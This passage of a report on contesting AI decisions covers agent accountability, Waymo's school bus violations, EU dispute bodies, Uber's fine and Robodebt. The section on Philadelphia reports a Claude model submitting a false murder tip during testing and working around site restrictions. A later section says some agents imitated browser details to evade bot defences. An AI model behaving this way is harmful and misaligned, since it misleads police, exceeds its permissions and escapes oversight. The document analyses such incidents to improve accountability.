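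AI can also make complaining easier. KFF describes tools that draft appeals from a patient's records and the terms of her plan. A guest in PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* feared an arms race, with insurers responding by using more AI. Reviewers will probably receive more weak cases in polished letters. They should judge whether the disputed fact is true, and not penalise people for using software or for writing clumsily.

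### Fear and anonymity

Some people can use the channel but are afraid to. Residents of one Indian village said a local leader had moved them down the list for housing because they had not supported him in an election. The Boston applicant who won her appeal, an immigrant from El Salvador, had been reluctant to start it because she did not want to "stir up trouble", and she said she would not appeal again.

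An organisation can accept complaints in three ways:

- **Anonymously.** This protects the sender best and is enough to report a general fault, such as a camera that misreads number plates. It cannot lead to a correction in one person's file. A reference number would let staff ask the sender questions without learning her name.
- **Confidentially.** The reviewer knows who complained, but the staff who deal with her every day do not. This suits a claimant who must see the same caseworker next month.
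- **Openly.** A landlord cannot reconsider an application without knowing whose it is, so some complainants have to be identified.

For the last group, the organisation has to make retaliation difficult. It can keep complaints out of the records that staff consult for later decisions, and check from time to time whether people who complained have since been refused or investigated more often than similar people who did not. A fraud department should also say whether it will use information from a complaint to open an investigation, and if it will, it should not promise that complaining is safe.

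Fear rarely shows up in complaint statistics, because frightened people stay silent. Charities may notice it first, when clients describe a problem and then ask them not to report it.

### Help from someone who knows the system

The helpers whom Karusala and her colleagues met did more than pass on information. The Irula charity's staff accompanied applicants who felt unable to speak to officials, and tracked applications until they knew which official had each one. The lawyers in Boston coached clients to answer briefly and stay calm at hearings.

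Helpers matter in health insurance too. Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites a nursing home operator who had helped his residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". He had a financial interest in keeping the residents, but he also had staff and experience that a sick person lacks.

Finding the people who need help is a separate problem. In India the charity's staff went door to door in villages with clear boundaries. The Boston housing authority put details of legal services in its refusal letters, but people did not always use the services. Case managers also looked for clients through schools and the housing court. An organisation could ask on its complaint form whether the person wants an adviser to call, and pay towards the adviser's costs. Advisers should not depend on the organisation for most of their income, or they may become reluctant to press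 complaints hard. If people with advisers win far more often than people with similar cases but no adviser, the channel is too hard to use alone.

The organisation also has to accept requests from helpers. Colorado's August draft defines identity verification as confirming that a request comes from the consumer or a legally authorised guardian. A strict reading would let a case manager help fill in the form but not submit it. Requiring a signed permission that names the helper would protect privacy nearly as well and exclude far fewer people.

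### Complaints by groups

Some faults become visible only when people compare their cases. Near Chennai, officials repeatedly refused a widow's benefit card to a woman whose husband had disappeared, and to others in the same position, because they had no death certificates. When the women went to the collector's office together and drew press attention, the collector issued the cards immediately. Each refusal had followed the rules, and the group's complaint showed that the rules did not fit their situation. Complaining as a group also makes it harder to single out one person for retaliation.

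In Boston, a lawyer was preparing a case against a tenant-screening algorithm that seemed to reject people who had rent vouchers. He worked with housing charities to find and help rejected applicants. With enough cases, his team could investigate which kinds of applications the software accepted.

Privacy law has long centred on individuals, but AI can also harm neighbourhoods and communities. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, find that recent American and European laws increasingly involve affected groups in the governance of AI and data. They argue that the law should go further and treat these groups as holders of rights. They propose several versions of a group right to contest AI systems, and collective ways to use existing individual rights. Officials can consult a residents' association about a police forecasting system and then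 ignore it, so a right to contest the system would strengthen the position of residents who object.

The association may not speak for the people whom the system affects. If most of its members are homeowners who like the extra patrols, it may say little about the young tenants whom officers keep stopping. A national charity might prefer a famous court case to a quiet settlement that would get one woman her flat. Representatives can also accept an offer that the people they represent would refuse. Officials offered some Irula families land elsewhere, which an outsider might have counted as a success, but the families refused it because they wanted to keep their community together.

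The Irula charity reduced this risk by employing local staff from Irula communities. Its lawyer thought legal action should build on what the community had already tried, and he stayed out of the community's protests. Most organisations that receive a complaint cannot inspect a charity so closely, but they can ask whom it consulted and whether anyone disagreed. They should also keep individual complaints open, so that a settlement binds only the people who accepted it.

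The proof an organisation demands from a group should depend on what the group wants. If the group reports that a camera misreads number plates, the organisation can test the camera, and it hardly matters who sent the report. To have one tenant's record changed, the group needs her permission. Changing how a system treats a whole neighbourhood affects people who never joined the group, so before agreeing to this, the organisation should publish the proposal and let them object.

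## Software agents and driverless vehicles

A rejected tenant at least hears from the landlord, who can explain the decision in the refusal. A supplier who gets a mistaken order from a software agent receives no such notice, and neither does a pedestrian whom a driverless car nearly hits. They may see only the consequence, such as goods on their way to a stranger or a car driving off. The supplier may not know that software placed the order, and by the time she finds out, it is too late for a review to prevent the loss, though it can still compensate her.

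The facts in dispute are different too. The tenant objects to something in her file, while the supplier needs to know which agent wrote to her, who told it to, and whether it had permission to place orders. The company that runs the agent probably has this information in its logs, but the supplier needs an action identifier to retrieve it.

### What developers publish about agents

Developers describe what their agents can do in much more detail than what happens after an agent makes a mistake. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, all released since 2020. They chose documents with enough detail to assess at least two of an agent's controls, and did not aim for a representative sample. As a check, they searched a research database, read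 the 15 most promising of the 917 different records it returned, and found no reason to add any.

One person coded all the documents. A function counted as clearly documented only if the text gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise its role. For contestability, the document had to describe a way for someone to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review was not enough. Recovery meant undoing or remedying an effect in the outside world, so retrying the task did not count.

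| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

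Some rows add up to 62 because the coder judged that the function did not apply to one document.

Thirty documents clearly recognise that agents affect people other than their users, but only one clearly describes how anyone could challenge what an agent did. That document is about designing contestable AI in general and does not describe a working agent.

Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that their audit measures only what is publicly documented, not everything that exists. A paper that tests whether an agent can book flights would have little reason to describe the airline's complaints desk, even if the desk may work well. The 17 sources that were not research papers showed the same pattern, but that is a small group. The count for tools is high partly because the sample included only documents that showed some means by which an agent acts. Only one person coded the documents, so it is unknown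 how many of the "partial" ratings a second coder would have changed.

A gap as wide as 30 to one would probably remain if a second person coded the data, but it does not show what share of agents leave outsiders without recourse.

### One booking in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages to find where accountability fails. One of their examples is an airline's service agent. Suppose Daniel asks such an agent to move him to an earlier flight, and it also moves his colleague Mei, who is on the same booking. Mei cannot make the earlier flight, and her ticket is non-refundable.

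1. **Permission:** who authorised what. Daniel could agree to change his own flight. His login also gave the agent access to Mei's, but that did not give him authority over her plans.
2. **Action:** the step that changed something. The agent searched for flights and read the fare rules without affecting anyone. The harm came from one instruction to the booking system, which cancelled Mei's seat.
3. **Trace:** the evidence that connects Daniel's request, the airline's policy, the instruction and the result. A bare log would show the cancellation but not whether anyone had asked for it.
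4. **Checkpoint:** a pause before the change. Daniel should see both passengers' names, the new times and the final price. If the agent asks only "Shall I proceed?", he will probably say yes.
5. **Validation:** a separate check that can stop the change. Software could compare the passengers in Daniel's request with the passengers whose seats would move. If the same model checks its own summary, it may well repeat its mistake.
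6. **Recovery:** undoing the change or making up for it. The airline can give Mei her seat back if it is still free. Otherwise she needs another flight or compensation.
7. **Contestation:** a challenge by someone the action affected. Mei needs a reference for the change, the rule the airline applied, and somebody who will review it and can offer a remedy. She should not need Daniel's login to get any of this.

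The airline could do well on the first six stages and still fail Mei if its only complaints page requires logging in to Daniel's account. The stages also depend on each other. The harder an action is to undo, the more checking it needs beforehand, so a cancellation needs a checkpoint, unlike a timetable search. If the agent asked for approval at every click, Daniel would stop reading the requests.

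The seven stages are a way to inspect a system. Shi and DiFranzo leave to later research the question of whether such controls change outcomes. They suggest interviewing affected people and auditing complaints to see whether someone like Mei can find the responsible company and get a correction.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during a test by its developer, Anthropic, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips from the public. The model claimed to have possible information about one of the murders listed there. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, its task was to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them.

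The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent the form. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date as 7 October. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

Anthropic itself discovered the problem in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Two days after contacting the police, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified had "minimal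 real-world impact" and that it had notified each government agency involved.

The police took it more seriously. In a statement that Fortune quotes, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers" and called on technology companies to take all necessary steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. They complained that nobody informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*) and called the delay "unacceptable" (The Business Times, October 2026, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*). Police officials also met representatives of the company (Rosenberg, 2026, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*).

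Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Сизов adds that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. Cutting access is the more dependable measure because it works however the model behaves. But it protects outsiders only from tests, and customers' agents need to be online to do their work.

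Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. The Philadelphia tip looks different because the form was open to anyone and the model had been told to perform tasks on the page. A test that let the model fill in forms but blocked it from submitting them would have avoided the problem.

A complaints form would not have helped the police, because they did not know they had anything to complain about. Even a detective who read the tip would have had no reason to contact an AI company about a message from a supposed witness. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to its test. A company whose agents act on strangers therefore has to search for its own mistakes and inform the people affected, because few of them will be able to report those mistakes themselves.

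The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. A company could find such submissions sooner by routinely checking every form its agents submit during tests, and report them sooner by setting a deadline for telling the recipient, such as three days after discovery. The tip did little damage, partly because it ended up in spam. Detectives might otherwise have spent days on it or raised the hopes of a victim's family.

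### Identifying the agent behind a message

Web standards have long included a way to contact whoever runs a piece of software. RFC 9110, the 2022 standard for the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, describes an optional field called "From", which contains an email address. The standard strongly recommends, but does not require, that automated programs such as crawlers fill it in, so that a website's owner can reach the person responsible if a program causes problems, such as sending too many requests.

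The field is easy to include and would help a website owner whose booking form an agent keeps filling in. But anyone can enter a false address, and the standard advises websites not to use the field to authenticate visitors. Also, only people who can read the web server's logs would see it. A detective who opens a tip sees the text entered in the form but not the technical data sent with it.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing a method called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The website that receives the request looks up the published key and uses it to check that the signature was made with the secret one.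 OpenAI added this kind of signature to its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

The signature shows which company operates the agent, but not which of its many requests reached the supplier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an agent carries credentials that show who authorised it and what it may do, and the user can revoke them. A supplier's ordering system could check those credentials and refuse an order that the agent had no authority to place.

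| Method | What an outsider can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "From" field | An email address for whoever runs the program | Easy to fake, and visible only in server logs |
| Signed request | Which company operates the agent | Does not by itself give a contact or identify the user's instruction |
| Identifier for each instance | Which session or task the action came from | Useful only if the operator keeps a matching record |
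| Delegation credential | Whether someone authorised the agent to do this | Can reveal the user's identity |

These methods work best together, with the result shown where a person will see it. An agent's order could end with one line giving the name of the company that operates the agent, a reference for that order and an address for complaints. The supplier could use this line without understanding cryptography, while her software checked the signature to confirm that the line was genuine.

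Most agents offer nothing like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents and finds that most do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. At least six imitated technical details of a person's browser, which helped them get past websites' defences against bots. Like the audit by Shi and DiFranzo, the index relies largely on public information, so some developers may do more than it records.

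Developers have a commercial reason to disguise their agents. Many websites block bots, so an agent that identifies itself may fail at a task that a disguised rival completes. Websites could change this by admitting signed agents that behave well and blocking disguised ones. But a few large websites might then decide which developers' agents could use the web. A public list of reasons for refusal and a way to challenge a refusal would reduce this danger.

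### Traceability and the user's privacy

Identifiers that help the supplier can expose the person who uses the agent. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find a refuge from a violent husband. If each request included her email address, the operators of every website the agent visited would learn who she was. RFC 9110 addresses this risk for ordinary browsers, which should not send an email address in the "From" field unless the user has deliberately set it up.

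Number plates are a better model, because a pedestrian can read one but cannot use it to look up the owner's home address. An agent's reference could likewise mean nothing to the supplier but let the operator find the record. The operator would forward the supplier's complaint to the user and reveal the user's name only with consent or when the law required it. Each action should have a different reference, because websites that saw the same one every time could compare their records and build a profile of the user.

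This protects the user from strangers but not from the operator, which would hold a detailed history of the user's requests. Only nine of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. The researchers warn against trying to fix weak accountability by logging more, since a complete log may be useless to an outsider and still invade the user's privacy. They propose several views of the same record. Engineers would see the errors, auditors would see the permissions, and the affected person would see only the action that involved her, its claimed basis, the company responsible and the available remedy. Mei would learn that a request from Daniel's account had moved her flight, but nothing else about what he had asked the agent to do.

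Deciding how long to keep the record is harder. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have found the tip. But keeping everything for years would attract thieves and lawyers in unrelated disputes. Shi and DiFranzo suggest different retention periods for different kinds of action, with the company preserving the relevant evidence once a dispute begins. Payments, messages and submitted forms cause most of the harm to outsiders, so an operator might keep a short record of them for a year. Within a few weeks, it might delete the list of pages the agent only read, because those pages reveal the most about the user's private life.

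None of this works well against someone who wants to stay hidden. A person who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer can leave out the identifier, and no company will have a log. Identifiers mostly help people whom a reputable company's agent has harmed by mistake. They are still very useful, because a fraudster would not answer complaints even if he could be identified.

### California's rules for driverless vehicles

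Driverless vehicles already carry the kind of identifier that software agents lack. They have number plates, usually display the operator's name, and record their surroundings with cameras and other sensors. A pedestrian who reports the plate, the time and the street gives the company enough to find the right footage.

Even when a driverless car could be identified, someone was not always held responsible for what it did. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a car that had made an illegal U-turn and found nobody inside. It belonged to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers could not issue a ticket without a driver, so they told the company about the mistake.

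California had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 to deal with this, and the law took effect on 1 July 2026. Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, a term that covers companies like Waymo. The law and the regulations the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 also require companies to respond quickly to emergency services.

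| Situation | Who can act | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle breaks a traffic law | Police officers | Send the notice to the DMV | 72 hours |
| A firefighter or police officer needs help with a vehicle | Emergency responders | Answer a dedicated telephone line | 30 seconds |
| Vehicles must stay out of an emergency area | Emergency officials | Direct vehicles to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |

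Each vehicle must also let emergency responders at the scene speak to a remote employee. This matters if, for example, an empty car is blocking a fire engine and nobody has time to look up a phone number.

Notices of noncompliance, which are not fines, let the DMV learn about violations from the police as well as from the company, and investigate patterns. The new regulations also let the department restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where and when it operates, without suspending its permit. For a large company, the possibility of such restrictions is probably a stronger incentive than a traffic fine would be.

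The short time limits are appropriate, since two minutes can matter at a fire. They also show that a company can answer calls almost at once. But only officials have these rights. A pedestrian who had to jump back from the kerb can complain to Waymo, the DMV or the police, but the rules do not entitle her to a reply from the company. Keeping the public off a 30-second emergency line is reasonable, because the line would be useless if it were always busy. A slower line for everyone else, with its number on the car, would cost little and would let the company save footage it would otherwise delete.

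### School buses in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, has tested more thoroughly than anyone would have liked whether well-documented complaints can get a whole fleet repaired.

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. A Texas school district has cameras on its buses that record vehicles driving past illegally. On 20 November 2025, the district wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had done this 19 times since the school year began in August. One car drove past moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the child was still in the road. Waymo had told the district that it had updated its software, but at least five of the violations happened in November, after that update.

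The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had fixed the fault, but Waymo declined.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had already opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. The fix was a software update that didn't require a garage visit, and Waymo told the regulator that it had installed the update by 17 November.

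The violations continued after the update. The district recorded its 20th on 1 December and at least four more by the middle of January. *Wired* later reported that between those dates the district had provided buses so that Waymo could collect data on their lights and stop signs. On 23 January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

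The board's preliminary report describes a violation on 12 January that had a different cause. A Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote employee a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Better recognition software might have made the question unnecessary, but the company also had to look at how its staff answered such questions.

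An official with the district's police pointed out that 98% of drivers who get one ticket for passing a bus do not get another. The comparison with Waymo is effective but not quite fair, because the district was counting every Waymo car in the city as one driver, while a single person may meet a stopped school bus only occasionally. A fairer measure would be the number of violations per stopped bus encountered.

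Waymo replied to its critics that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and none of the school bus violations in Austin had injured a child. Both points matter in deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, but they are a weak answer to the district, which had identified a specific, recurring fault that could kill someone.

The district was also an unusually strong complainant. It had video of each violation and staff to compile the cases, and a regulator was already interested. A parent at a bus stop would have seen one car go past once. If Waymo had relied on reports from parents, it might have taken much longer to discover how often the fault occurred.

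Even with these advantages, the district could not make the company stop while it worked on a repair. Complying would have been a heavy burden, since the two periods add up to more than eight hours a day and include the times when many people travel to work. Some passengers would have driven themselves instead, which has its own risks. But Waymo could have offered a narrower restriction, such as using the district's timetable to keep its cars away from streets where buses were picking up children. When a fault could kill a child and the first repair has already failed, the company should accept such a restriction until it can show that the next repair works.

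## Reviewing complaints and correcting the system

Waymo changed its software after the Austin school district complained, but its cars kept passing school buses. An organisation that receives a complaint has to put things right for the person who sent it and find out whether the same fault is harming others. If it does only the first, a faulty system can keep running for years.

### From acknowledgement to repair

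If a tenant-screening company receives a complaint from an applicant whose report lists another woman's eviction, it should acknowledge the complaint the same day and give her a reference number, a contact and a date by which it will answer.

Someone then has to judge how urgent the complaint is. Taking complaints in the order they arrive is fair only if waiting harms everyone equally. This applicant will lose the flat on Friday, so she should go ahead of someone who wants an old address removed. The company will probably know about her deadline only if its complaint form includes a question about deadlines.

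If the answer might come too late, the company should pause the effect of the score. It can mark the report as disputed and ask the landlord to wait until Thursday, though it cannot hold the flat itself. The employee who first reads the complaint needs the authority to do this, or the landlord may rent the flat to someone else while the employee looks for a manager.

Next, the reviewer gathers the data behind the score, the source of that data, the model version, the landlord's rule and whatever the applicant has sent. This record has to show the system as it was on the day of the decision, because an updated model may give a different score, which would not explain the original one.

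The applicant should see this evidence too. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation*, based on 168 legal cases, that people cannot mount a real challenge if they get an explanation without access to evidence. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. The company should also have to show that the eviction was the applicant's, since it can look up the court file and she can hardly prove that she was never evicted.

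The reviewer should then ask what the right decision is on the correct facts. If he asks only whether the software worked as intended, he may well uphold the score, because the software processed the wrong record as designed. In his reply, he should answer each point the applicant raised, explain what the company has changed, and tell her where to go if she disagrees.

The company should correct the report and send the new score to every landlord who bought the old one. It can then close her complaint, but it should keep a separate file on the fault open until someone has found out why the software confused the two women and searched for other applicants with the same problem.

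### Choosing the reviewer

A company can assign a complaint to another AI system, the staff who handled the case, a separate internal unit or an outside body. Outside bodies are the most independent, but they usually cost more and know less about the system.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions. They classify ways of contesting decisions by whether precise rules or broad standards govern the procedure, and by whether people get only a procedure or also a substantive right, meaning a ground on which they are entitled to win. They illustrate the combinations with four existing procedures.

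| | Mainly a procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | US copyright takedowns: after an objection, a website restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues | US credit card disputes: the card company must acknowledge a billing error within 30 days, and cannot collect the disputed sum while it investigates |
| Broad standards | GDPR, Article 22: people can contest certain automated decisions, but the article does not say how | EU "right to be forgotten": search engines must remove results about a person that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive |

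The more precise the rules are, the less it matters who applies them. If a camera system charges a car's owner for a lorry's journey, a junior clerk can cancel the charge, and so can software that checks the vehicle register. Another AI system is a poor choice to review the complaint if it relies on the same data as the first, because it will probably repeat the mistake.

When standards are broad, the employee who made the first decision may interpret them to defend it, so a separate unit should review the complaint. People who are guaranteed only a procedure have the most to gain from an outside body, because the company can follow every step and still confirm every decision. Even an outside body needs a standard to judge the decision against, such as the company's own published rules.

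These options work well in sequence. Front-line staff or software can grant a complaint as soon as they find a clear mistake, but only someone outside the original team should be able to reject the complaint.

### What the EU's outside bodies have achieved

The Digital Services Act created the largest current experiment with outside review by letting people take disputes with online platforms to certified independent bodies. Eleven such bodies were operating in September 2026. They mostly review decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts, but they also hear from people who reported a post that the platform left up, the group that most resembles affected third parties.

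Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes with six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It mainly judges whether a platform followed its own policies. Decisions took 65 days on average.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
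| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of these cases, but most of the wins were defaults in which nobody examined the platform's decision. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it did examine. The figure was 63% when the platform had left reported content online, and 52% when it had removed a user's content.

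As with appeals against American health insurers, these figures do not show the overall error rate. Internal appeals to platforms succeed less often. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions internally and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

Winning a dispute often changes nothing, because the centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. The centre reviewed content that platforms had left up, much of it hate speech, in more than 1,000 disputes brought by three civil society groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. It disagreed with the platforms in 68% of these disputes, but it knows of only a handful in which they carried out its decision.

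A second body, User Rights in Berlin, tracks compliance more closely. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, reports that the body received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. Overall, 64.9% of outcomes matched its recommendations. The rate was nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform did not need to act. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases.

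Platforms corrected their own decisions in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, after seeing the complainant's explanation but before User Rights ruled. This suggests that a quick internal review can settle many disputes, though the rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another.

Outside researchers carried out the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026. It concludes that the system works but is still developing, and that its effectiveness depends partly on good-faith cooperation between the dispute settlement bodies and platforms. On 4 December the Commission asked for evidence for a wider evaluation of the law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

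Lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because experts feared that binding ones would privatise the work of the courts. But an AI company that sets up its own outside review can agree in advance to accept the results. Without that agreement, the company could ignore a default ruling, which would then be of little use to a rejected tenant. The company should also have to hand over the record.

### What makes human review real

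A real reviewer has the authority to change the result, enough information to tell when it is wrong, and enough time to check. Uber's system for deactivating drivers had no reviewer.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's drivers use its app, but they did not ask for software that could cut off their income. Between 2018 and 2022, that software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it flagged possible fraud or ratings that were too low, and permanently deactivated some when the ratings stayed low.

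The case began in 2020 with 171 French drivers and a human rights group, which complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR because no human took part in them. They significantly affected drivers, who could no longer take rides or earn money through the app. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

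According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, with no final court decision as of 8 October. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them.

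An appeal after the fact might not have satisfied the authority, whose deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The fine also came six years after the drivers complained, which is another reason not to leave the first check to an outside body.

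Uber's case was easy to judge because no human was involved. A company is harder to judge when its employees approve nearly everything the software recommends. The Dutch authority's draft guidance from March 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software, and to use that authority when warranted. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, adds that reviewers should see why the system flagged the particular person. Reviewers also need the time, training and standing to disagree. A reviewer who must close 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

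Even skilled people defer to software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

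Other research suggests that people are no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found this in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, which they describe in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Reviewers may therefore defer to a colleague's refusal as readily as to a score. The safest approach is to show them the evidence first, and reveal the score and the original decision only after they have recorded their own view.

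### Robodebt

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that challenging one decision can expose an error that affects many people. But an organisation can lose case after case without changing the system, as happened in Australia.

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government accused hundreds of thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits. The scheme used a simple calculation rather than machine learning. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their tax records, which often covered a whole year. If the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly across the year.

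Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no earnings. The software would average her income over the whole year, to A$500 a fortnight, and count that amount as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips that were several years old.

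People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way several more times that year. The department accepted the rulings in those cases and did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have been public. Because the tribunal did not publish first-level rulings of this kind, other people with the same problem could not easily learn about them or cite them.

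The same thing nearly happened in court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, and her case ended without a ruling on the scheme. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the department dropped her debt too. In November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. The judge who approved a later settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

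A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry criticised the departments' failure to act on the tribunal's rulings. It recommended a system to identify rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended regularly publishing significant first-level rulings.

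Better information might not have been enough, because government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and ministers expected the scheme to save a great deal of money. An organisation therefore also needs a rule that makes it hard to ignore a reviewer's ruling against it. If a reviewer overturns a decision for a reason that could apply to other people, the organisation should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct the other cases, appeal the ruling or publicly explain why it will do neither. Meanwhile, it should stop making similar decisions if they could cause serious harm.

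Abiri similarly calls for remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes.

### Four tiers of recourse

In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, Mushkani (2026) proposes a four-tier procedure that would let residents challenge a city's AI system as well as its individual outputs. The examples here are set in a hypothetical city that uses AI to score its pavements from street photographs and decide which to repair.

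| Tier | What residents can challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informal correction | Inaccurate documents or public information | The city's website wrongly says that the scores cover every street |
| 2. Output contestation | A particular output and the data behind it | A wheelchair user disputes a good score because the photograph is older than the roadworks |
| 3. Use contestation | Use beyond the approved purpose, with a request to pause it | The city starts using the scores to find street vendors and fine them |
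| 4. System-level challenge | Systematic harm, which can lead to an audit, a fresh approval process or a decommissioning review | Residents' groups show that scores are too high across poor districts |

The third tier fills a gap in most complaint procedures. A street vendor may accept that the pavement score is accurate and still have a good objection to the city's use of it.

Robodebt's critics needed the fourth tier. One resident alone would struggle to prove systematic harm, but Mushkani also treats clusters of complaints as grounds for pausing a pilot or reconsidering an approved system. The city would therefore have to compare complaints instead of leaving residents to find one another. An independent office would hear appeals and could order audits.

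No city has yet tested the whole arrangement. According to the thesis, tight budgets, procurement law and suppliers' claims to intellectual property could weaken the arrangement. A city might also find it hard to shut down a system it has spent years building, so before launch it should set the conditions for a decommissioning review.

### Complaints that harm other people

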